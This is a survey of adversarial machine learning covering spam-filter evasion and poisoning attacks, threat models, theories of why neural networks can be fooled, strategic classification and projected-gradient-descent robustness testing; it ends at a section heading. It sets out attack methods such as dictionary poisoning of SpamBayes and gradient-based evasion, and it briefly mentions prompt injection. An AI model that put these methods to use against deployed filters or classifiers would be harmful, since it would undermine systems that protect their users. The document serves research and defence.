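# Robustness of machine learning against adversaries who adapt, and why so little of it reaches deployed systems

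## What it means for an adversary to influence a learning system

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. To build a spam filter, an engineer collects messages that people have marked as spam or legitimate and runs a program that learns from them how to label new ones. This works well as long as nobody gains from a wrong answer, but a spammer does gain, and can test messages on the filter and rewrite them until they get through. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. In this field, an adversary is a person or program that deliberately shapes a learning system's inputs or training data to make it fail.

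Spam filtering was the field's first test bed, and the filters of the early 2000s were simple enough to work through by hand.

### How a filter learns, and what its test score measures

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. For a spam filter, the input is a record of which words a message contains, and the label is "spam" or "legitimate". Naive Bayes, the most popular filter of the time, counts how often each word occurs in each kind of mail. Lowd and Meek explain in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that it reduces to a list of weights and a threshold. A word's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail, so "Viagra" gets a positive weight and a word typical of office correspondence gets a negative one. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks it if the total passes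 the threshold.

Training means setting those weights from the labelled examples. The engineer then runs the filter on messages held back from training, and the share it labels correctly is its accuracy. This is called clean accuracy when nobody has tampered with the messages. According to *SoK*, a survey of security in machine learning by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), this score predicts how well the filter will do after launch only if the training messages, the test messages and the messages that arrive after launch are all drawn from one probability distribution. Loosely, they must come from the same source.

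### Accident and search

That condition often fails without any malice, as when fog comes down or a road sign fades. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) gives the example of photographs from a different camera than the one that took the training pictures. Accuracy drops in such cases, but fog doesn't tend to settle on the signs the classifier is most likely to misclassify.

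How a spammer rewrites messages depends on the filter. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that methods for drifting data let the source change over time but do not let that change depend on the classifier. In their experiments, a filter trained on one collection of mail and run on a quite different one did only marginally worse than a filter trained on the second collection. But when they let a simulated spammer add up to twenty well-chosen words to each message, naive Bayes missed all 481 spam messages in a test collection.

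A low average error rate doesn't help much against an adversary who chooses the inputs. Papernot and colleagues note that a classifier could in principle score 100% in testing while being wrong about any number of inputs that the ordinary source never produces. An adversary can find those inputs.

The programmer John Graham-Cumming ran both versions of the experiment on his own spam filter, POPFile, presented them in January 2004, and recounted the results in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006). When he added random words to a short spam message, only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. He then put a remote image in each message to see which ones arrived, and trained a second filter on the words in those. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message past the filter. Because he could see which messages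 got through, he was able to exploit even this low error rate.

Paul Graham, whose essays had popularised this kind of filter, made a reasonable argument that this couldn't happen. A spammer would need words especially common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as the names of friends, and had no way of learning them. In August 2003, *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) still reported a filtering rate above 99.7%. Graham was right that spammers couldn't guess the words, but his argument overlooked that they could learn them from feedback, and that many users share filters in which the innocent words are the same for everybody.

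### Ordinary and adversarial risk

Two formulas capture the difference. The ordinary risk of a classifier f is

R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)]

Here x is an input, y is its true label, and f(x) is the classifier's answer. L, the loss, is a number for how bad that answer is; in the simplest case it is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. E, the expectation, is the average over everything the source produces, with common inputs counting for more. With the simple loss, ordinary risk is just the error rate. Adversarial risk puts a maximum inside the average:

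R_adv(f) = E[max over changes δ within budget ε of L(f(x + δ), y)]

The symbol δ stands for a change to the input, and x + δ is the changed input. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the test allows, for instance twenty added words. The maximum selects the permitted change that does the most damage to each input separately. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that a model misjudges it. The label y does not change, because adding words to spam doesn't make it legitimate mail. Goodfellow and colleagues insist on this condition. If the adversary physically replaces a stop sign with a yield sign, a classifier that answers "yield" is correct.

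An adversary can always choose to change nothing, so adversarial risk can never be lower than ordinary risk, but it can be much higher. Dalvi and colleagues tested a naive Bayes filter on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. On unaltered mail, the filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones, for 96 errors, or 3.3%. When the spammer altered only the spam, within the twenty-word budget, the errors rose to 483, or 16.7%, two more than if the filter had let everything through. Under the simple loss, one minus the adversarial risk is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the classifier still gets right under the worst change allowed.

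### Evasion, poisoning and threat models

The attacks described so far are all evasion, which means changing an input to a finished model so that it gives a wrong output. Prompt injection, a recent and related attack, hides instructions in material that a language model reads. Poisoning means changing the training data so that the model itself is faulty. Early usage was loose, and Graham-Cumming's title covers both kinds of attack.

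Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley clearly demonstrated poisoning against SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads. The adversary sends messages full of ordinary words, in one version an entire English dictionary of 98,568 entries. The victim correctly marks them as spam, so the filter, when next retrained, treats those words as signs of spam and starts to filter out legitimate mail. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, about 1%, the filter was so unreliable that most users would have been better off without it. That percentage somewhat understates how much text the attack required, because the messages were enormous. At 2% of the mail, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the other messages combined.

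A less noticeable version of the attack targets a single message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. With 300 attack messages, an adversary who guessed only 30% of the target's words changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases. Nelson and colleagues also tried a defence that measures each message's effect on the filter's accuracy before admitting it to the training set. In a small test, it caught every dictionary-attack message and rejected no normal ones. It failed against the single-message attack because that attack affects a message that hasn't arrived yet.

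Whether a filter is secure depends on the threat model, which specifies what the adversary wants, what it knows, what it can change and what resources it has. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 review of the field by Biggio and Roli, organises the subject around the adversary's goal, knowledge and capability. Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the adversary has the full model including its weights, to black-box access, where it can only send inputs and see outputs. Dalvi and colleagues assumed white-box access. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called that assumption unrealistic and studied black-box access, with a spammer who sends messages to a test account behind the filter and watches which ones the filter blocks. More than half the time, their method found a disguise whose cost was at most 17% above the minimum possible. Biggio and Roli point out that even an adversary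 with black-box access knows what the system is for, and so roughly what kind of data went into it.

An attacker's knowledge can even change which of two filters is safer. In *Good Word Attacks*, Lowd and Meek compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter. Both use weights and a threshold, but the maximum entropy filter sets its weights directly to separate spam from legitimate mail. They counted how many words a spammer had to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

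| What the spammer has | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Public word counts, no feedback | 112 words | 149 words |
| A few thousand test messages | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
| Tens of thousands of test messages | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

The maximum entropy filter was more accurate, missing 31% fewer spam messages at the same rate of wrongly blocked mail, and it was harder to beat by guesswork. But it was much easier to beat once the spammer could run tests, because it put very large weights on a few words that the spammer could then find. Whether tens of thousands of tests are worth running depends on the spammer's budget. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 tests reasonable for a word list that will get ten million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that guards a thousand accounts.

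### The advantage of moving second

In the formula for adversarial risk, the maximum comes after f is fixed. Deployment has the same order: a company releases a filter, and the spammer studies it and then writes. Going second is worth something in any contest where one side's loss is the other's gain. Let L(f, a) be the defender's loss when the filter is f and the adversary's plan is a. Then

min over f of max over a of L(f, a) ≥ max over a of min over f of L(f, a)

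A defender who chooses a filter after seeing the adversary's plan never suffers more damage than one who commits first and lets the adversary reply, and usually suffers less. To see why, let L(f, a) be the damage that plan a does against filter f. For any filter f₀ and plan a₀, the worst plan against f₀ does at least L(f₀, a₀) of damage, and the best filter against a₀ allows at most that much.

Dalvi and colleagues tested a spam filter against a spammer who knew how it worked. By altering its messages, the spammer raised the number of spam messages the filter missed from 94 to 481. The filter's designer, knowing the spammer's plan, then built a new filter. For each innocent-looking message, the new filter works out which spam messages the plan would have turned into that exact message and adds up their probabilities. Missed spam fell to 93, and the filter no longer blocked any legitimate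 mail.

The filter recovered that well because the spammer did not respond to its adjustment. Lowd and Meek objected that the scheme gives the spammer complete knowledge of the old filter and none of the adjustment. An adaptive attacker, one who changes method after learning what the defence is, would respond again. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep responding, under simplifying assumptions, the game never settled. Overused "good" words became signs of spam, the spammer dropped them, and after a round they were good again.

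In practice the defender can move second by retraining. In Lowd and Meek's tests, good-word attacks cut the amount of spam that two filters blocked by between 63% and nearly 100%, and retraining on the attacked messages restored both filters to about their original performance. They noted that this relies on retraining faster than spammers can find new words. The poisoning attack on SpamBayes also depends on the filter being regularly retrained on incoming mail.

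### From 2004 to 2013

Many papers date the field from 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that imperceptible changes to a picture could fool deep neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition. Biggio and Roli call this a misconception and date the field from the spam papers of 2004. They have a stake in the earlier date, since some of the neglected work is their own, but the spam papers do contain most of the field's basic concepts, including the adversary's budget, search and cost.

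In 2006, Marco Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning was fit for hostile settings and classified attacks along three axes. For a spam filter, the axes are whether the adversary influences the training data or only new messages, whether the attack lets spam in or keeps legitimate mail out, and whether it targets one kind of message or all messages. Later threat models largely build on this scheme.

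Linear classifiers, which just add up weights, had proved easy to evade, so researchers turned to nonlinear ones, where the effect of one feature depends on the others. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and reported that their most aggressive attack beat the nonlinear version on only 0.025% of the files. They suspected that the nonlinearity was protecting it. Biggio, Roli and their colleagues suspected that the attack had failed because it was suited to linear models. They computed the gradient, the direction in which the classifier's score changes fastest, and moved the input along it step by step towards "legitimate". This method evaded nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. An attacker without access to the real model could train a substitute on similar data, craft inputs that evaded it, and use them against the real one. Šrndić and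 Laskov later used the method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors like theirs were vulnerable after all, so the 0.025% had reflected the weakness of their earlier attack.

Szegedy's group arrived at much the same technique while trying to find out what image networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would flip its label, and expected that change to be visible.

### Three meanings of "scarcity"

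The complaint that there is too little work on adversarial robustness can mean three things. One is that there are few papers, a claim that was already hard to defend in 2018, when Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 published in two years.

Few studies look at deployed systems, meaning a model in real use together with the filters, rules, limits and people around it. Researchers have made this complaint since the field began. Fawcett (2004), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, observed that researchers generally treated spam as a static text-classification problem, and that realistic data were hard to acquire and share. The spam papers fit this description. Lowd and Meek had half a million real Hotmail messages, but they attacked filters they had trained themselves. Nelson and colleagues attacked a popular program's learning method, using an archive of old mail.

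The last meaning is that few defences are in use, though how many depends on what counts as a defence. Researchers usually mean a change to the model, such as adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks generated during the process, or a certified defence, which proves that no change within the attacker's budget alters the output. Graham-Cumming advised operators of spam filters to retrain regularly and to deny spammers feedback, for example by switching off remote images. Denying feedback would have stopped his own attack without changing any of the filter's weights.

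## Mathematical results on why learned models can be fooled

Since the work of Szegedy's group, researchers have argued about why changes too small to see can fool an image network. Most of the proposed explanations come with a theorem or a toy model in which small changes provably do great damage. Every explanation must also account for the fact that people still name the altered images correctly, so whatever makes robustness hard can't make it impossible for every visual system.

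### Small changes that add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks can be fooled because they are too linear, whereas early explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. They started from a linear classifier like the naive Bayes spam filter, but with each weight multiplying a pixel value.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose every weight has size 0.1, some positive and some negative, and the adversary may change each number by 0.01, which is two or three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The adversary raises the numbers with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. Each change then adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 to the score, and all 3,072 changes together add 3.07. In general, with d inputs,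 weights of average size m and a change of ε to each input, the score shifts by εmd.

If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel. The sum of d random signs typically has a size of about √d, so the score moves by only 0.001 × √3,072 = 0.055. Coordinated changes of the same size move the score √3,072, or about 55, times as far. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, the ratio is 388. This is why camera noise can leave a classifier's answer unchanged while an invisible pattern of the same strength changes it.

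Goodfellow and colleagues calculated how a deep network's loss changes with each pixel value, then moved every value by ε in whichever direction raised the loss. If the network is close to linear near the image, this single step is nearly the best attack available. On handwritten digits, with ε set to 0.25, which leaves the digits readable to people, one network got 89.4% of the altered images wrong. Training similar networks on randomly noisy digits barely helped. They still got 86.2% wrong with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. This fits the arithmetic, since random noise hardly changes the score.

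The argument is weakest in its step from linear classifiers to deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced a network's output along the straight line from an image to its attacked version. The line crossed many regions with different linear formulas, and tended to cross more of them than a line in a random direction. The network therefore isn't linear at the scale of the attack, and the argument doesn't hold exactly. But the one-step attack still works, which suggests that the slopes in neighbouring regions agree well enough for small changes to keep adding up.

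The linear argument doesn't rule out robust vision models. A linear classifier can't keep its output constant around each training example and still give different outputs for different examples, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network with enough units can represent a function that does both. Ordinary training doesn't optimize for such a function.

### Features that predict well and break easily

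The arithmetic explains how the damage accumulates, but not why a classifier relies on such fragile patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it relies on them because they really do predict the label. Maximising clean accuracy does not favour a dog's ears over a faint texture shared by photographs of dogs if both predict "dog" equally well.

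They define a feature as any function g that turns an input into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · g(x)] > 0

which means that its sign tends to agree with the label. It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst change within the budget:

E[min over changes δ within budget ε of y · g(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary inputs but fails this test, because the adversary can turn agreement into disagreement.

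To show that photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. They took an image of, say, a dog, picked another class, such as "cat", and altered the image slightly until a standard classifier classified it as a cat. They then labelled the image "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on only these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

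| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal Restricted ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label picked at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The bottom row is the most surprising because every dog there gets the same wrong label. A network that learned from what people see would call normal dogs cats and score worse than chance. The network must have learned from the alterations instead, and what it learned carried over to normal photographs.

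This also explains why an attack built for one model often works on another that somebody else trained, because both models have learned the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled-looking images. The original attacks most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images.

The experiment used real photographs, a big advantage over the theorems that follow. It doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way, and Ilyas and colleagues cite examples by Preetum Nakkiran that don't exploit useful features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also questions whether the experiment's features count as useful, because they came from models trained on labels. A pattern that helps one such model may mainly help other models trained the same way.

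On this account, human vision passes the test partly because people limited the test to changes that people ignore. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a human phenomenon. An animal that saw faint textures as vividly as we see ears might think the altered image of a dog looked a lot like a cat.

### A distribution where accuracy and robustness conflict

If fragile features carry real information, a classifier that ignores them should lose some accuracy. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a constructed data distribution.

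The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. Suppose p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.01, which puts the mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. The sign of the average therefore matches the label about 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature alone.

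Now suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06. This is small compared with the strong feature's value of 1, but for an input with label +1, it is enough to move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03. Averaging the weak features then gives the wrong label about 99.9% of the time.

A cleverer way of combining the features can't escape this. The theorem states that a classifier with a clean error rate of α has robust accuracy of at most

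α · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy.

The reason is easiest to see in the inputs where the strong feature contradicts the weak ones. On clean data, these make up 5% of cases: the strong feature is wrong, and the right answer follows the weak ones. Under attack, they make up 95% of cases: the strong feature is right, and the adversary has reversed the rest. The two kinds of input are statistically identical, so the classifier can't know which it has in front of it. Suppose it follows the strong feature on a share s of them. This costs it 0.05s in clean accuracy and gains it 0.95s under attack, a ratio of 1 to 19. (In the other 5% of attacked cases, all the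 evidence points to the wrong label, and a classifier that got those right would do terribly on clean data.)

More training data doesn't help, because the conflict is in the distribution. The conflict depends on p being less than 1, meaning that no robust feature is always right. This is doubtful for photographs. If images of different classes always lie more than 2ε apart, a classifier that gives each point the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust within ε. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) combined a theorem of this kind with measurements on image datasets and concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic". Its measurements cover only the images in those datasets, so they don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on new ones.

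Training can also fail to find a good classifier even when one exists. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, on a distribution they constructed, a standard training method gets more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, even though a robust classifier with 95% accuracy exists. In practice, adversarial training tends to lower the clean accuracy of image classifiers.

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" notes that people are less accurate than models on some benchmarks, potentially because the models use brittle features that people ignore. Human vision would then be subject to the same trade-off, giving up some accuracy for robustness. That seems believable for telling apart a hundred breeds of dog, but less so for telling a truck from a car.

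### The number of examples

Learning a robust classifier can require more data than learning an ordinary one, even when a classifier that is both robust and accurate exists. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes that form round clouds of points, one centred on a vector θ and the other on −θ.

When d = 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise added to each entry has a standard deviation of 6, a single labelled example is enough for good clean accuracy. The classifier's weights are the example multiplied by its label. For a new member of the positive class, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,700, so its sign is right more than 99% of the time. The weights are mostly noise, but that noise is independent of the noise in the new input, so their products mostly cancel when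 summed.

An adversary can exploit the noise in the weights. If it can change each entry by 0.25, it moves every entry against the sign of its weight, whether the weight reflects θ or chance. The weights average about 4.85 in size, so by the linear argument the score shifts by 0.25 × 4.85 × 10,000, or roughly 12,100. This exceeds the original score of 10,000, so most inputs are misclassified. Averaging sixteen examples cuts the noise in the weights from 6 to 1.5. The same attack then shifts the score by about 3,600, and most inputs are still classified correctly.

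Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning in this model needs between ε²√d / log d and ε²√d examples, up to constants, whereas one example is enough to learn to classify unperturbed inputs accurately. With fewer examples than the lower bound, no learning method gets robust accuracy much above one half.

But a different distribution can remove the need for extra examples. In their other model, every entry of an input is exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need far more examples to be robust, but if the classifier first rounds each entry to the nearer of the two values, it erases any small change and one example is again enough. Scans of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which probably helps explain why robustness was achieved early on them.

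Neither model fits photographs, and for those Schmidt and colleagues had only suggestive evidence in 2018. A network trained on attacked CIFAR-10 photographs resisted attacks on nearly all of its training images but on only 47% of test images. Too little data would produce that gap, but other things could too.

The proof assumes a learner who starts with no knowledge of where θ is. People don't learn to see from scratch in that sense. If evolution has already given them some knowledge of which differences matter, the bound is a poor guide to how many examples they need.

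### How close the nearest error is

More training data reduces a classifier's errors, but in high dimensions almost every point can be close to an error even when errors are very rare. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, using a classifier that has to determine which of two concentric spheres a point is on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3.

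A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A search for errors then started from random points on the inner sphere and moved only along that sphere, so the correct label never changed. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

On an ordinary globe, heights above and below the equator spread evenly between the poles. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, whichever direction one calls "up", nearly all the surface is in a thin band around the equator, with heights of around 1/√500, or 0.045. If a model's errors cover 1% of the surface and form a cap around the pole, the cap reaches down to a height of about 0.10, so most points are only about 0.10 away from an error. A cap is the best case for the model, because a theorem of geometry shows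 that any other error region of the same size is at least as close to the average point.

This gives a bound that doesn't mention the classifier's design. If it is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √d

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. In 500 dimensions, the limit is 0.10 at 99% accuracy and 0.21 at 99.9999%. Making the classifier ten thousand times more reliable only doubles the distance an adversary has to cover.

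The bound does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such a classifier is possible on the spheres. Gilmer and colleagues got one by training a simpler network, whose form suits spheres, on unlimited data. When they trained it on a million examples, most of its 500 coefficients were wrong. Its estimated error rate was still only about 1 in 10²⁰, but it had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) also reached near-perfect robust classification on the spheres, using a different method.

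The argument is much weaker for natural images. Gilmer and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits by constructing a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies as far from the rest as they could manage. The average distance to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. The geometry of digits therefore allows errors to be about five times further away than the network's are, so something else must account for the difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere result probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, since real images aren't spread evenly over a sphere and may lie near some lower-dimensional structure.

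Human vision also suggests that images are not like the spheres. People do misidentify things, so if images were like the spheres, almost every picture would have an almost identical neighbour that people get wrong, and we don't seem to come across these. But this evidence is limited, because nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so nobody has searched human vision for errors as thoroughly as researchers have searched networks.

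### The number of parameters

Another possibility is that the networks are too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the greatest amount by which a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. A small L means a smooth model that small alterations can't move far. Their theorem concerns a model with P parameters that fits n training examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it must have

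L ≥ √(nd / P)

Fitting n examples takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd, where d is the number of input values per example. For the standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each, a model with 60,000 parameters has a Lipschitz constant L (the most its output can change per unit change in input) of at least about √784 = 28. Removing that factor takes about 47 million parameters.

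The proof starts with one smooth function, chosen before anyone sees the data. On a high-dimensional sphere, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, for the same reason that nearly all the surface is close to the equator. The function is therefore very unlikely to match n noisy labels by chance, and Bubeck and Sellke bound the probability by about e^(−nd/L²). A model with P parameters can represent roughly e^P different functions. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels, P must be at least nd/L², and rearranging this inequality gives the theorem.

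Bubeck and Sellke then made a rough estimate for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs. Each image has about 200,000 values, but the pictures vary in far fewer independent ways, so they guessed at an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude lower. By this estimate, a good robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the largest networks trained robustly for the task had between 100 million and 1 billion. Perhaps nobody had a robust ImageNet model because existing networks were too small. Bubeck and Sellke rightly call this kind of reasoning "highly speculative". It depends on the guessed dimension and equates a small Lipschitz constant with high robust accuracy on new images, which they list as an open problem.

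The theorem shows that a model must be large to fit the data smoothly, but a huge model can still be jagged. It assumes noisy labels, parameters of bounded size and data with a sphere-like property called isoperimetry. It does not apply if training stops before the model fits the noise.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) showed that for general distributions, which need not satisfy isoperimetry, order n parameters may be enough, rather than order nd. *Does Order Matter* (2026), which reviews this line of work, gives the matching lower bound on L as order n^(1/d). With 14 million images and an effective dimension of 40, one of the published estimates for ImageNet, the bound is about 1.5, which barely restricts L. So whether robust vision needs enormous models depends on how photographs are distributed, which nobody knows in the required detail.

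People aren't a counterexample here. A human brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, far more than the estimate asks for.

### Overlapping features

The most recent explanation is based on how networks represent features internally. A layer with m units describes its input with m numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in m-dimensional space. Networks appear to represent features as directions in that space, and they represent many more features than there are dimensions. The directions therefore can't all be at right angles to each other, so the features overlap, which researchers call superposition.

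If feature j has direction vⱼ and strength aⱼ, then reading off feature j gives

aⱼ + the sum over all other features i of aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

The reading for a target feature includes interference, which is the sum of small contributions from other features that overlap with it. This sum stays small in a normal image because only a few features are active. An adversary can slightly change many features at once, choosing the sign of each change so that they all push the reading the same way. Suppose 1,000 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, and the adversary changes each by 0.02. The reading moves by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1, as if the target were fully present. With random signs, it would move by about 0.03. This is the same sum as in the linear argument, with features in place of pixels.

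Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea in toy networks that squeeze 100 features through 20 units. They controlled how much the features overlapped by changing how often each one was active. More overlap made the networks more vulnerable, apart from a dip at one arrangement where features sit in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the overlap. They could not change the overlap directly in a real image network, so they relied on indirect signs. A tool for separating superposed features worked better on adversarially trained networks, which suggests that features overlap less in those networks. In the last layer, a strong attack also activated 2.8 times as many features as a clean image, but a weaker one-step attack activated hardly any extra.

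Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made sharper predictions in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small networks on an artificial task in which the right answer is always known, and predicted the best attack from the overlaps between features. A standard search for attacks found nearly the same attack, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is identical and random directions score 0. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

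Their experiments also suggest one reason attacks transfer between networks. When features often occur together, a network has fewer ways to arrange them. Separately trained networks learned nearly the same arrangement when features in the data were strongly correlated, and 98% of attacks transferred. When the features were uncorrelated, the arrangements differed and only 5% of attacks transferred.

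On CIFAR-10, the results depend on how tightly the network has to pack its classes. When Stevinson and colleagues forced ten classes through two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted the attacks' side effects on the other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, even though attacks still succeeded. The two-dimensional network was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% clean accuracy compared with 89.3%. However, they got a correlation of 0.79 without a built-in limit on dimensions by using a strong form of a common training penalty that pushes networks towards fewer effective dimensions.

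Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that it is sufficient to cause them, and the figure of 0.16 supports this weaker claim. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that their measurements on deep networks cover the final layer, where the classes are known, but not the features in earlier layers.

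The superposition explanation conflicts with that of Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute fragility to patterns in the data that are predictive but easy to alter, which would mean that cleaning the data helps. If superposition is responsible, the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with, and giving the network more room for features would help instead. Neither superposition paper tests whether brains pack features in the same way, so human vision isn't yet evidence for or against the idea.

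### Opponents who keep adapting

In all of these results the classifier stays fixed and the adversary responds once. Dalvi and colleagues found no stable outcome in the spam game once both sides could keep responding, and a simplified version shows why. A filter can trust the innocent words on list A or on list B, and the spammer can pad messages with words from either list. Spam gets through when both choose the same list. If the filter trusts A, the spammer uses A. The operator then switches to B, the spammer follows, and the cycle repeats.

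John von Neumann proved in 1928 that games like this have a stable solution if the players can randomise. If the filter chooses its list by a secret coin toss for every message, half the spam gets through whatever the spammer does, compared with all of it if the filter commits openly to one list. Randomness recovers part of what the defender loses by moving first. The proof requires that one side's loss is exactly the other's gain, which is only roughly true of spam because an operator also has to avoid blocking legitimate mail. The spammer must also be unable to discover the outcome of the toss before writing the message.

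Sometimes a decision rule can't be kept secret. A lender may have to tell applicants what score they need, and applicants will then try to raise their scores. Strategic classification is the study of how people change their features in response to a published rule.

Suppose the applicants who deserve a loan are those with a true score of at least 600. Raising a score by one point costs $20 in cosmetic measures that don't make anyone more likely to repay, and getting the loan is worth $1,000. An applicant will therefore pay for up to 1,000 / 20 = 50 points. If the lender publishes a cutoff of 600, everyone with a true score of at least 550 gets the loan. If it anticipates this and publishes 650, the people who reach the cutoff are exactly those who started at 600 or more. The lender still moves first, but it has already accounted for the applicants' response, so it doesn't need to change the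 cutoff again. In this model, the perturbation budget follows from what the adversary stands to gain and what each change costs, rather than being chosen by a researcher.

The solution harms some qualified applicants. Someone with a true score of 610 already deserved the loan but now has to spend $800 to get it. The solution also fails if costs differ between applicants. If wealthier applicants can buy points at $10 each, they can afford 100 of them, so the cutoff of 650 admits them with true scores as low as 550, while everyone else needs 600. And some ways of raising a score, such as paying off debts, make a person a better borrower, so the lender shouldn't want to cancel them out.

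Human judgement does not solve this problem, because a loan officer who applies the same published cutoff by hand will face the same applicants with the same inflated scores.

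## Laboratory tests of image classifiers and game-playing programs

Robust accuracy depends on the worst change that the budget allows, and for a large network nobody can find that change with certainty. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 photographs lets the adversary move each pixel value up or down by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. Each of the 3,072 values in an image then has up to 17 options, which allows up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of the image. Researchers therefore run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A weak attack misses errors, so this count can overstate the model's robustness but cannot understate it.

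### Following the gradient

The standard attack is the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, repeated with smaller steps. For each test image, it goes like this:

1. Shift every pixel value by a small random amount within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss. For each pixel value, this gives the direction, up or down, that makes the model's answer worse.
3. Move every value a fixed distance, such as 2/255, in that direction.
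4. If a value is now more than 8/255 away from the original image, bring it back to that limit.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with α for the size of the step, each round computes

x_new = clip(x + α · sign(gradient of L(f(x), y)))

where "clip" is the fourth step. The method is called projected gradient descent. If the model still labels the final image correctly, that image counts towards its robust accuracy.

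RobustBench, a public leaderboard and software library for these tests, includes a small example. A fairly robust model classified 46 of 50 photographs correctly before any attack. One attack made it misclassify 19 of those, leaving 27 correct, or 54%. A simpler attack left 58% correct, so using that attack alone would have slightly overstated the model's robustness.

### Putting the attack inside training

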